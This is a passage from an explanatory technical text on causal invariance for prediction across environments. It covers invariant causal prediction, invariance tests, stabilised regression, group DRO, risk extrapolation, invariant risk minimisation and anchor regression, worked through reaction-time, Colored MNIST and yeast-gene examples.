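If the training subjects differ only in the variance of their brain activity, the two-input model is invariant even though $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. It also predicts better for new people who differ in the same way, with half the error. More generally, according to Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, the smallest invariant set with the best predictions contains all the parents of $Y$ under standard conditions on the graph. It may also contain children of $Y$ that the environments do not directly affect, and other parents of those children.

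Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone fails even when nobody's rating scale changes, because the regression coefficient of $Y$ on $X_2$ is $\tfrac23$ if the variance of $X_1$ is 1 and $\tfrac56$ if it is 4. When reaction times vary more, a high rating is more likely to come from a slow response and less likely to come from noise in the rating, so the best prediction follows the rating more closely.

The set $\{X_1\}$ is the only set of inputs that is invariant under both of the first two kinds of change. An analyst could therefore identify it from training subjects who differ in both ways, but not from subjects who differ in only one. Peters and colleagues observe that in the extreme case, where all the environments are identical and the variables are normal, every set of inputs is invariant. Passing the test across five very similar people is therefore weak evidence that a relationship will hold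 in new subjects.

The main gap between theory and use is that an analyst can test whether a relationship is invariant across the training environments, but the guarantee for a new environment requires it to hold there too. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption that nobody can test on the training data, and they believe no substantial result about domain generalisation is possible without something like it. If two sets of predictors both pass the invariance test in training but only one will hold for the next person, the analyst cannot tell which one from the training data.

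### Why a candidate model may fail the test

Badly built variables, the first of Weichwald and Peters's three reasons for failure, can destroy an invariance that exists. This happens when a variable adds together two causes with unequal effects, as total cholesterol does. Let

$$Y := aA+bB+N_Y,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are independent causes with variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and suppose the data contain only the sum $Z=A+B$. The regression coefficient of $Y$ on $Z$ is then

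$$\frac{a\,v_A+b\,v_B}{v_A+v_B}.$$

This coefficient is an average of the two effects, weighted by how much each cause varies. If $a=b$, the coefficient is $a$ in every environment, and the sum predicts $Y$ as well as the separate causes do. If the effects differ, the coefficient changes whenever the ratio of the two variances changes, even though the mechanism of $Y$ has not changed.

Take $a=1$ and $b=-1$, with a noise variance of 1. In a population with $v_A=4$ and $v_B=1$, the coefficient of $Z$ is 0.6. In another with $v_A=1$ and $v_B=4$, it is $-0.6$, so the same total appears harmful in one population and protective in the other. If we train on the first population and predict in the second, the mean squared error is 11.4, whereas always predicting the average would give 6. A model with $A$ and $B$ as separate inputs has an error of 1 in both populations. Even in an experiment, the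 effect of raising $Z$ by one unit would depend on which component was increased.

An EEG electrode picks up a mixture of many sources, and a voxel in a brain scan averages over many cells. If the sources in a mixture have different effects on behaviour, the mixture may have no stable relation to behaviour, even if the underlying mechanism is stable. So a lack of invariance in the recorded signals does not show that people's brains work differently. Separating the sources may recover the invariance.

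Missing variables cause a different problem. Suppose fatigue, $H$, increases both the activity $X$ in a brain region and the reaction time, but nobody measured it:

$$X := H+N_X,\qquad Y := X+H+N_Y.$$

With all variances equal to 1, the regression coefficient of $Y$ on $X$ is 1.5. It exceeds the causal effect of 1 because high activity is also a sign of fatigue. In a new environment where the variance of $N_X$ is 9, activity is a weaker sign of fatigue and the coefficient drops to 1.1. The relation between $X$ and $Y$ has changed even though the new environment altered only the input, not the mechanism of $Y$ or the fatigue. Step 3 of the argument fails here because the part of $Y$ that $X$ does not cause is not independent of $X$.

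A predictor that uses the true causal effect can still do badly in a new environment. If the variance of $N_X$ rises to 9, a predictor with the causal coefficient keeps its training error of 2, while the error of the regression rises from 1.5 to 3.5. But if the variance of fatigue rises to 9 instead, the causal predictor's error rises to 10, while the regression's rises only to 3.5. Bellot and van der Schaar describe the same trade-off in their simulations. Causal predictors deteriorate quickly when unobserved confounders (hidden common causes, like fatigue here) vary more, while predictors that minimise average error adapt better to this shift but worse to interventions on the inputs.

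When the environment acts on the outcome itself, there may be no invariant relationship, as in the last column of the table above. For example, hospitals may use different diagnostic criteria, or some people may respond more slowly than others at the same level of brain activity. Bühlmann notes that, with enough data, every set of inputs will then fail the test unless effects happen to cancel exactly. The analyst avoids a false causal claim but has no invariant set of inputs to use for prediction. Occasionally the analyst can measure the variable through which the environment acts. If older people are slower and age accounts for the whole difference, adding age as an input restores the invariance.

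### The objection that people's mechanisms differ

The mechanisms themselves plausibly differ between people. People learn, age and adopt different strategies for the same task, so the relation between brain activity and behaviour may vary between them. In economics, the related problem that people adapt to new policies is known as the Lucas critique. If no mechanism is common to everybody, the invariance principle is still true, but there is no mechanism to apply it to.

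Weichwald and Peters draw their reply from the philosopher James Woodward, who treats invariance as relative to a set of changes, so a relationship can hold under some changes and break under others. For instance, the extension of a spring is proportional to the weight hanging from it until the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring, but the relationship is still useful for lighter weights. Similarly, a model of reaction times needs to hold across the differences between its training subjects and its future users, not for all human beings at all times.

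This answers the objection in principle, but the causal argument can no longer establish that a given relationship will hold for new people, because it assumes that the differences between people leave the mechanism unchanged. That assumption is empirical, and data from held-out people provide evidence about it only for the kinds of difference found among those people.

Some variation in the mechanism does no harm. Bühlmann points out that the regression coefficients may be the same everywhere while the error distribution varies, and that an analyst can then test the coefficients alone. Arjovsky and colleagues allow this in their version of the example, where the variance of the noise in $Y$ may differ between environments up to some limit. The coefficient from regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone is 1 in every environment, but in a regression on both inputs, the weight on $X_2$ is 0.50 if the noise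 variance is 1 and 0.91 if it is 10. A causal model could therefore still transfer between steady and erratic people, although it would predict the erratic ones less accurately.

A difference in the average response is more serious. Suppose a new person is slower by a constant $c$ at every level of activity, so that $Y := X_1+c+N_Y$, and uses the rating scale normally. The causal model's error rises to $1+c^2$. The two-input model's error rises only to $0.5+c^2/4$, because the rating depends on the actual reaction time and so reflects $c$. For $c=2$, the errors are 5 and 1.5. Including the rating made predictions worse in the earlier calculation, where the rating's own mechanism changed, but it limits the error here, where the outcome's mechanism changed. Which model is safer for new people therefore depends on which of the two mechanisms varies more between them, and we cannot determine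 that from causal theory alone.

The principle offers even less support for decoding imagined movements, where the brain signals are probably effects of the outcome. In such cases, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues expect the relation between inputs and outcome to change whenever the inputs shift. The relation can still hold if "left" and "right" are equally common for everyone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "left" given a signal then depends only on how many times more often that signal accompanies "left" than "right". A decoder can transfer if this ratio is the same in different people, but that is an assumption about how people produce the signals, which an unchanged mechanism for $Y$ does not guarantee.

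## How can performance across environments be used to choose a model?

A laboratory with data from several people can compare candidate models in two ways. It can score each model on people left out of training, or test whether the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome stays the same from person to person. Scoring works for any model, including a neural network that takes raw signals. Researchers mostly use the second method to choose the inputs for a regression.

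### Summarising the scores on left-out people

Leave-one-environment-out validation produces one score per environment for each model, so the laboratory needs a rule for turning several scores into one. Suppose two classifiers have these accuracies (in %) on four left-out people:

| Model | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
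| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 78 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 76.5 | 75 | 75.2 |

Model A has the higher mean, but model B is ahead on the other two summaries.

The mean is the right summary if the four people are a random sample of future users and an error is equally harmful whoever it affects. With only four people, though, it is a rough estimate. A leads B by 12, 13 and 14 points for three people and trails by 25 points for the fourth. A's mean lead is 3.5 points, with a standard error of 9.5, so data from a few more people could easily put B ahead.

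Choosing the model with the highest minimum score suits a laboratory that cares most about the person for whom the model works worst. This method uses the worst result so far as a guide to the worst result to come, but if four people have been tested and a fifth is drawn at random from the same population, the fifth has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below all four. The minimum also depends on a single person, whose low score may be due to chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 75% for each of ten people and each contributes 50 trials, the lowest of the ten observed scores will be about 66% on average.

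Subtracting the standard deviation is a compromise. If accuracy varied normally between people, about 84% of them would score above the resulting value, so the rule resembles the quantile criterion of Eastwood and colleagues. But the amount to subtract is a choice that can change the ranking, and Model A would come first if the laboratory subtracted less than 0.19 standard deviations. The rule also penalises unusually good results. A model with scores of 76, 76, 76 and 100 gets 70, while a model that scores 76 for everybody gets 76, even though the first model does at least as well for every person.

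None of these summaries can detect a weakness that doesn't appear in the training people's data. In the reaction-time example, if all the training people use the rating scale in the same way, the model that includes the ratings scores best under all three rules, even if the next person uses the scale very differently.

### Testing for invariance directly

In a linear model, a set of inputs $S$ passes a test of invariance if the data show no significant difference between environments in the regression coefficients or in the residual variance (the variance of the prediction errors). Both comparisons are needed because the coefficients can be equal even when the residual variances differ, as in an example from Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. The outcome $Y$ has variance 1, and a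 proxy is $X_2 := sY + N_2$, where the noise $N_2$ also has variance 1. The factor $s$ is ½ in one environment and 2 in the other. The coefficient from regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ is $s/(s^2+1)$, which equals 0.4 in both environments, but the residual variance is $1/(s^2+1)$, which equals 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

Peters and colleagues use a test that the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960. For each environment $e$, they fit the regression to the data from all the other environments and use it to predict the outcomes in $e$. Let $D$ be the list of prediction errors. If $S$ is invariant and the noise is normal, then

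$$\frac{D^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} D}{\hat\sigma^2\, n_e}\;\sim\; F\big(n_e,\; n_{-e}-|S|-1\big).$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of records in $e$, $n_{-e}$ is the number in the other environments, and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the residual variance in the other environments. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ accounts for the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. The ratio is close to 1 if the errors in $e$ are about as large as expected from the other environments. Peters and colleagues reject $S$ if the p-value for any environment is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of environments.

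The Chow test uses almost the same calculation as leave-one-environment-out validation, but it tests whether the errors on the left-out person are larger than usual, whereas validation measures how large they are. A model that is equally poor for everyone therefore passes the test, and an accurate model may fail it because it does slightly worse for one person.

Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few data. Suppose five people take part in the reaction-time study and the fifth adds a constant $m$ to every rating. The model being tested averages brain activity and the rating. If the other four people provide plenty of data and $\alpha$ is 5%, the chance that the test on the fifth person rejects the model is roughly as follows.

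| Records from the fifth person | $m=1$ | $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 44% |
| 20 | 19% | 96% |
| 200 | 97% | nearly 100% |

When $m=2$, the model's predictions for this person are worse than those from brain activity alone (a mean squared error of 1.5 against 1). With five records, though, the test fails to reject the model more than half the time, so a small study may keep a harmful proxy. When $m=1$, the model's predictions are better than those from brain activity alone (0.75 against 1), but with 200 records the test almost always rejects the model, so a large study may discard a useful proxy.

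Peters and colleagues also propose fitting one regression to all the data and comparing the mean and variance of its residuals between environments. This doesn't account for uncertainty in the coefficients, but it is faster and extends easily to logistic and nonlinear regression. For normal data, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest Levene's test, which compares only variances and would therefore miss a constant offset such as $m$. As an alternative, they suggest a kernel test of whether the residuals are independent of the environment label, which can also detect differences in the shape of the residuals' distribution.

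If the noise does not simply add to the prediction, as when the outcome is a class such as "left" or "right", comparing residuals may miss part of the change. The analyst can then test conditional independence,

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid X_S,$$

which is the definition of invariance itself, with $E$ for the environment. Such a test makes no assumption about the form of the relationship, but it requires records with similar inputs from different environments, and these become scarce as the number of inputs grows.

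### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues introduced, uses such tests to identify causes.

1. Test every subset of the inputs for invariance at level $\alpha$, including the empty set.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the inputs that appear in every subset kept:

$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\ \text{not rejected}} S.$$

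Let $S^*$ be the set of causal parents, and assume that it is invariant. The method then guarantees that

$$P\big(\hat S\subseteq S^*\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because a valid test rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. When it is not rejected, $S^*$ is among the subsets kept, so their intersection contains only inputs in $S^*$. Mistakes about other subsets do not affect this argument, so the analyst does not need to correct for testing many subsets. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, restate the rule for a single input, which the method reports as a cause if the tests reject every subset that leaves it out.

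Peters and colleagues checked the guarantee in 100 kinds of simulated system, with 1,000 datasets each. Their method, invariant causal prediction, reported a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, as intended, while each of the other methods did so in at least 40% of datasets for some systems. But the other methods were often better at finding the complete set of causes. LiNGAM, which exploits non-normal noise, was best at this in 54 of the 100 systems, and invariant causal prediction was best in 23.

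The guarantee covers false causes but not missed ones, so an empty answer always satisfies it. The intersection is empty whenever the empty set passes. In the reaction-time example, if people differ only in how they use the rating scale, reaction times have the same distribution in everybody. The empty set then passes, and the method does not report brain activity even though it is a cause. The intersection is also empty if two subsets with no input in common both pass, which is likely when two inputs are near copies of each other. More varied environments help because the tests can then reject more subsets.

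Many subsets can pass, as in a study of education by Peters and colleagues. They analysed 13 attributes of 4,739 American pupils to find which ones affect the chance of getting a bachelor's degree. Their two environments were pupils who lived within ten miles of a four-year college and pupils who lived further away. Of the 8,192 possible subsets, 1,565 passed. Only the pupil's score on an achievement test and whether the father lacked a college degree had effects whose 90% confidence intervals, combined over all the subsets that passed, excluded zero.

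Li and Goeman get more information by accepting a weaker guarantee. In one of their simulations, eight of ten inputs are causes, but the original method finds only input 4 at a level of 20%. If the analyst requires only that the expected share of false causes stays below 20%, larger sets become acceptable, such as $\{2,4,5,6,8,9,10\}$, in which five of the seven are causes. Their other approach gives a lower bound on the number of causes in any set the analyst chooses. For example, it shows with 80% confidence that at least three of the inputs 1, 4, 6 and 9 are causes, but doesn't identify which ones.

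### The test on yeast genes

The yeast data offer a rare chance to check causal claims against experiments. Peters and colleagues treated the 160 samples of ordinary yeast and the 1,479 strains with one gene missing as two environments. Checking whether gene A affects gene B requires the strain without gene A, so that strain must be kept out of the analysis. They therefore divided the strains into three groups and left out the group that contained the strain needed for the check.

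For each target gene, they used boosting (a regression method that adds inputs step by step) to choose ten candidate causes from the other 6,169 genes, and tested subsets of up to three. They divided the 1% significance level by 1,479 to allow for the number of genes. They counted a claimed effect as correct if removing the cause moved the target's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal distribution.

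Six of the eight claims mentioned earlier were correct, whereas random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. At most two of each rival method's eight strongest claims were correct. The result depended on a safeguard against poorly fitting models. Peters and colleagues made no claim about a target unless at least one subset passed the invariance test with a p-value above 0.1. When they lowered this threshold to 0.01, the method made 21 claims, of which only nine were correct, though this is still far better than guessing.

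### Choosing an invariant set for prediction

The intersection is a poor basis for prediction because it leaves out every input whose causal role is in doubt. If all the environments are identical, every subset passes and the intersection is empty. The predictor then gives everyone the average outcome, although a regression on all the inputs would predict better and carry no extra risk as long as new environments are like the old ones. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore choose, among the subsets that pass, the one with the lowest error on validation data from the training environments.

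The table applies both rules to the reaction-time example, where $X_1$ is brain activity and $X_2$ is the person's rating. It assumes enough data for the tests to make no mistakes.

| What differs between the training people | Subsets that pass | Intersection | Most accurate subset that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Empty | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
| Variance of $X_1$ | $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
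| Offset $m$ in the ratings | Empty set and $\{X_1\}$ | Empty | $X_1$ |
| Both | $\{X_1\}$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |

In the first two rows, the rule for prediction keeps the rating, which is risky because the next person may use the scale differently. For more cautious users, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest making a prediction from every subset that passes and reporting the full range of predictions.

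The significance level of the test controls how much weight invariance gets. When the level is near zero, every subset of inputs passes and the method becomes pooled training on all inputs. As the level rises, fewer subsets pass, and once none do, the method needs a fallback, such as predicting the average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used the conventional 5%. In simulations with six inputs and 4,000 records per environment, their method had lower error in new environments than pooled regression. With more than five training environments, it did as well as a regression on the true causes.

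They also tested the method on the yeast data, predicting a gene's activity in a strain that lacked one of the input genes. For 39 target genes, the missing gene was a cause of the target, and pooled regression predicted well. For another 269, the missing gene was strongly correlated with the target but not a cause, and pooled regression made more severe errors than regression on the invariant subset. Regression on the invariant subset gave reasonable predictions in both cases. On a dataset about schools, the method was no better than pooling, perhaps because the schools did not differ enough.

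Choosing one subset of predictors is risky when many pass a stability test and some do so by luck. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced stabilised regression, which averages regressions over several subsets. It keeps the subsets that pass the test, discards those that predict clearly worse than the best of them, and gives the remaining regressions equal weight.

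This method aims to find the "stable blanket" of the outcome, an invariant set of inputs with the best possible predictions. It therefore contains the causes of $Y$ and may include some of $Y$'s effects, as explained earlier. If the environments disturb nothing, the stable blanket contains every input that helps to predict $Y$ once the others are known. If they disturb every input, it contains only the causes.

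Pfister and colleagues tested stabilised regression on 1,000 simulated systems in which the shifts in the test environments could be ten times as large as those in training. In 542 systems, all the useful inputs were stable, and most methods predicted about equally well. In the other 458, stabilised regression generalised better than ordinary regression. It also had lower error than an instrumental-variables method that has the same goal but doesn't use averaging.

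Their analysis also indicates that selecting stable inputs helps most when new people will differ more than the training people did. In a model with the same structure as the reaction-time example, pooled regression gives the rating a weight of $1/(2+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of the offset between training people. The weight is 0.5 if the offset never varies and 0.08 if $V=10$, so pooled regression already largely ignores an unstable proxy when the training people vary a great deal.

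A predictor can also be chosen by its worst-case risk instead of its average error. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* estimates this risk for each candidate by optimisation and selects the candidate with the lowest estimate. This criterion is closer to the aim of distributional robustness than average error is.

### The cost of searching through subsets

A set of $d$ inputs has $2^d$ subsets, so each additional input doubles the number to search. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues needed 1.57 seconds to search all subsets of ten inputs. At the same speed per subset, 30 inputs would take about 19 days and 40 inputs about 53 years. Pfister and colleagues consider a full search infeasible for more than about 15 inputs. An EEG study that measures five frequency bands at 60 electrodes has 300 inputs and about $10^{90}$ subsets.

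There are several ways to shorten the search:

- **Stopping early.** Invariant causal prediction can stop as soon as the empty set passes, or as soon as the subsets that have passed share no input, because the answer is then empty whatever the remaining tests show.
- **Limiting the size.** If $Y$ has at most three causes, 30 inputs leave only 4,526 subsets to test.
- **Screening.** A method such as the Lasso, which sets many regression coefficients to exactly zero, can first reduce the inputs to a manageable number. If the screening step loses a cause with probability at most $\alpha$, the guarantee of invariant causal prediction weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$.
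- **Sampling.** Pfister and colleagues found that about 1,000 random subsets were often enough for stabilised regression after screening.
- **Greedy search.** Rojas-Carulla and colleagues add or remove one input at a time, which took 1.21 seconds for 30 inputs but has no guarantee of finding an invariant subset.

Gu and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the problem in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They considered a very simple case with two environments, linear relationships, and variances and covariances that the analyst knows exactly. The task is to decide whether any subset of the inputs has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both environments. They showed how to translate any instance of 3SAT, a standard hard problem about whether a logical formula can be true, into this task. A fast method for finding invariant subsets would therefore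 also solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

The difficulty remains even if the data determine the right answer uniquely, and even if every non-invariant subset changes its predictions by a wide margin. This makes invariance harder to find than sparsity, which means depending on only a few inputs. For sparsity, the Lasso is quick to compute and usually predicts reasonably well, though it does not always select the right inputs. Gu and colleagues proved that no fast algorithm for invariant prediction can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in the worst case, but particular datasets may be much easier.

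Neural searches are not guaranteed to find the best subset of inputs. According to Gu and colleagues, a method from 2024 uses the "Gumbel trick", which replaces the yes-or-no choice of each input with a random number between 0 and 1 that gradient descent can adjust. This method performs well in practice.

Gu and colleagues' own method relaxes the requirement of invariance itself. They illustrate the reason with a classifier that tells cows from camels. In one environment, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, and in another the figure is 70%. An invariant predictor has to ignore the background because its reliability varies, although the background would still help in any new environment where the figure is above 50%. Instead of excluding such inputs, the method makes them costly to use:

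$$\min_\beta\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal E}\mathbb E\big[(Y^e-\beta^\top X^e)^2\big]\;+\;\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j\,|\beta_j|.$$

The first term is the average squared error over the training environments. The weight $w_j$ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary between environments when they use input $j$, so the objective penalises unstable inputs more. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives pooled regression. A large $\gamma$ gives the causal predictor under suitable conditions, and intermediate values retain some of the information in unstable inputs.

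Calculating the weights still involves comparing subsets, but the analyst can limit their size. Small subsets are enough if the relations among the inputs have a simple structure, though the analyst cannot know in advance whether they do. Without that structure, the method may need subsets of every size, and the computation would again grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

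## How can training itself aim at stability across environments?

The selection rules described so far compare models after training, and an exhaustive search for an invariant subset is impractical beyond about 15 inputs. Four well-known methods instead build the comparison between environments into the training objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the highest risk in any training environment, and risk extrapolation penalises differences in risk between environments. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation of the inputs on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Anchor regression penalises predictions that are too high on average in some environments and too low in others. The methods protect against different sets of new environments.

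The reaction-time example can show the differences. As before, $X_1$ is brain activity, $Y:=X_1+N_Y$ is the reaction time and $X_2:=Y+N_2+m$ is the person's own rating. Suppose there are two training environments of equal size, one with $m=-1$ and one with $m=+1$. The predictors worth considering have the form $(1-b)X_1+bX_2$, and their error for a person with offset $m$ is

$$(1-b)^2+b^2+b^2m^2.$$

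The three terms come from the noise in the reaction time, the noise in the rating and the offset. Pooled training minimises this error with $m^2=1$, which gives the rating a weight of $b=\tfrac13$.

### Minimising the worst training risk

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average risk with the maximum over the training environments:

$$\min_f\;\max_{e\in\mathcal E_{\text{train}}} R^e(f).$$

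Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) gives more weight to the training environment with the highest risk until no further change can lower the maximum risk across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so group DRO resembles pooled training with different weights on the environments.

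Group DRO protects against all mixtures of the training environments, because the risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the separate risks and so cannot exceed the largest of them. In the reaction-time example, the two environments have equal risk at every $b$, so group DRO also yields $b=\tfrac13$ and gives no extra protection against a person with a larger offset.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a further problem with large neural networks. These networks can fit every training record, which brings the training risk close to zero in all groups and leaves the objective with nothing to trade off between them. One task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. Pooled training and group DRO were both 41.1% accurate on the worst group. With a strong penalty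 on the size of the network's weights, which prevented a perfect fit, group DRO reached 86.7% and pooled training only 37.8%. The test groups were the same as the training groups, so this is evidence that group DRO can protect against a different mix of known groups, but not that it can protect against new ones.

### Penalising differences in risk

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) aims at environments beyond the mixtures. Its simpler version, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the training risks:

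$$\min_f\;\sum_{e}R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives pooled training, and a very large $\beta$ forces the risks to be equal. The reasoning is that a predictor whose risk varies between the training environments will probably vary more in risk when the environments differ more.

In Colored MNIST, a standard test problem, the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Predictions based on the digit's shape are right 75% of the time in every environment, because some labels are deliberately wrong. Each digit is also red or green, and predictions based on colour are right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Colour is therefore right between 80% and 90% of the time in any mixture of the two training environments, so group DRO does not favour shape.

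Risk extrapolation also considers combinations with negative weights. Eight times the first training environment minus seven times the second gives the test environment, where colour is right $8\times80-7\times90=10\%$ of the time. The protected set contains all such combinations up to a chosen limit on the negative weights. The variance penalty also favours the shape-based classifier, because its error is 25% in both training environments, while the colour-based classifier's error is 20% in the first and 10% in the second.

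V-REx had a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 22.3% for group DRO and 17.1% for pooled training. These figures overstate how well V-REx performs, because its settings came from Arjovsky and colleagues, who had used the test environment in selecting them.

The paper also proves that equal risks identify the causal mechanism if the assumptions of the invariance principle hold and the outcome is equally hard to predict for all values of the inputs. For a linear model, the proof requires three different interventions on each input. The reaction-time example has too little variation for this. The risk depends on $m^2$, which is 1 in both environments, so the variance of the risks is zero for every $b$. V-REx therefore also gives $b=\tfrac13$.

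### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, divides the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which transforms the inputs, and a classifier $w$, which turns the result into a prediction. It solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

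The constraint means that fitting a separate classifier to any one environment wouldn't improve predictions there. For the usual loss functions, this requires the average outcome at each value of the representation to be the same in every environment. Colour fails this requirement because a green digit has an 80% chance of being high in one environment and a 90% chance in the other. The noise in the outcome may still vary between environments, so IRM doesn't require equal risks. The protected set contains every environment, however different, in which the relation between the representation and the average outcome still holds.

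Solving this problem exactly would require finding the best classifier for each environment every time the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which makes $\Phi$ the whole predictor and multiplies its output by a fixed number, $w=1$:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2.$$

The penalty is zero if slightly scaling all the predictions up or down would not improve them in any environment. This condition is weaker than the original constraint, as the reaction-time example shows. The pooled predictor, with $b=\tfrac13$, is on average $\tfrac13$ too high for people with $m=+1$ and $\tfrac13$ too low for people with $m=-1$. Correcting these errors requires adding a different constant in each environment, so the ideal version of IRM rejects this predictor and uses $X_1$ alone. But rescaling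 the predictions doesn't improve them in either environment, so the penalty is zero and IRMv1 keeps the pooled predictor.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the practical version, IRMv1, can do worse than pooled training. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, and an outcome, each either 1 or −1. Shape matches the outcome 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error, assuming perfect knowledge of the training distributions and with the IRMv1 penalty at its limit ($\lambda\to\infty$).

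| Method | Prediction when shape is 1 and colour is −1 | Training, colour 80% | Training, colour 75% | Test, colour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ideal IRM ignores colour and loses no performance in the test environment. Practical IRM relies on colour even more than pooled training does, and its reliance grows as the penalty increases. Its predictions are not invariant in the intended sense. When shape is 1 and colour is −1, it always predicts 0.29, but the average outcome is 0.38 in the first training environment, 0.50 in the second and 0.98 in the test environment.

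More training environments of the same kind do not help. The condition that rescaling brings no gain is a linear equation in the reliability of colour, so a predictor that satisfies it at two levels of reliability satisfies it at all of them. Four predictors of the same symmetric form satisfy the condition: the zero predictor, the ideal one and two unwanted ones. Practical IRM selects the one with the lowest training error, which here is one of the unwanted two. In the original version of the problem, where colour is the stronger signal in training, practical IRM finds the right predictor. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on images with the reliabilities in the table. In the test environment, IRMv1 then performed about as well as pooled training, so its advantage disappeared.

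Even ideal IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues constructed environments in which two inputs each have an invariant relation to the outcome. Predicting from the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment. Predicting from the second gives a lower loss in all the training environments but a loss of up to 0.50 in others, so IRM selects it despite its higher worst-case loss.

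Finite samples cause more trouble, because chance differences between environments may leave no useful predictor that satisfies the constraint exactly. When Kamath and colleagues changed the probabilities in three training environments by 0.005 or less to imitate sampling error, practical IRM with an infinitely strong penalty predicted 0 for everyone. A weaker penalty avoids this, but there is no principled way to choose its strength. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) also notes that the penalty conflicts with the average-error term, so it can be too weak to enforce invariance or so strong that the network fails to learn useful patterns.

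A small penalty does not prove invariance either. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the best invariant one on nearly all the training data, so its penalty is close to zero. In environments far from the training ones, however, it behaves like a predictor trained on pooled data.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression has a more modest aim than IRM and a more precise guarantee. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, introduced it for linear models in which some variable from outside the system, the "anchor", causes differences in the data. Here the anchor is the environment label. For a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, let $\mu_e(b)$ be the mean residual in environment $e$ (the average of outcome minus prediction), $\sigma_e^2(b)$ the variance of the residuals around that mean, and $w_e$ the environment's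 share of the records. The objective is

$$\min_b\;\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b)\;+\;\gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2.$$

The mean squared error in an environment is $\sigma_e^2(b)+\mu_e(b)^2$, so $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors shared by all observations in an environment.

To fit anchor regression, the analyst centres the pooled data, multiplies each environment's mean of every variable by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaves the deviations from that mean unchanged, and runs an ordinary regression. With $\gamma=4$, this doubles the differences between the environments' means. Anchor regression is therefore pooled training on data in which those differences are exaggerated.

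In the reaction-time example, the mean residual is $-bm$. Since $m^2=1$ in both environments, the objective is

$$(1-b)^2+b^2+\gamma b^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $b=1/(2+\gamma)$. The table shows the error $(1-b)^2+b^2+b^2m^2$ for new people.

| $\gamma$ | Weight $b$ on the rating | Error at $m=0$ | Error at $m=2$ | Error at $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 1/3 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
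| 4 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| $\to\infty$ (causal predictor) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With $\gamma=4$, the objective equals the error for a person with $m=2$. Minimising it therefore gives the predictor described earlier that has the lowest worst-case error for offsets between −2 and 2, twice the range seen in training. This predictor has a higher error than least squares for typical people, 0.75 compared with 0.67 at the training offsets of ±1. It beats least squares once the offset exceeds 1.41, and the causal predictor beats both only when the offset exceeds 3.16.

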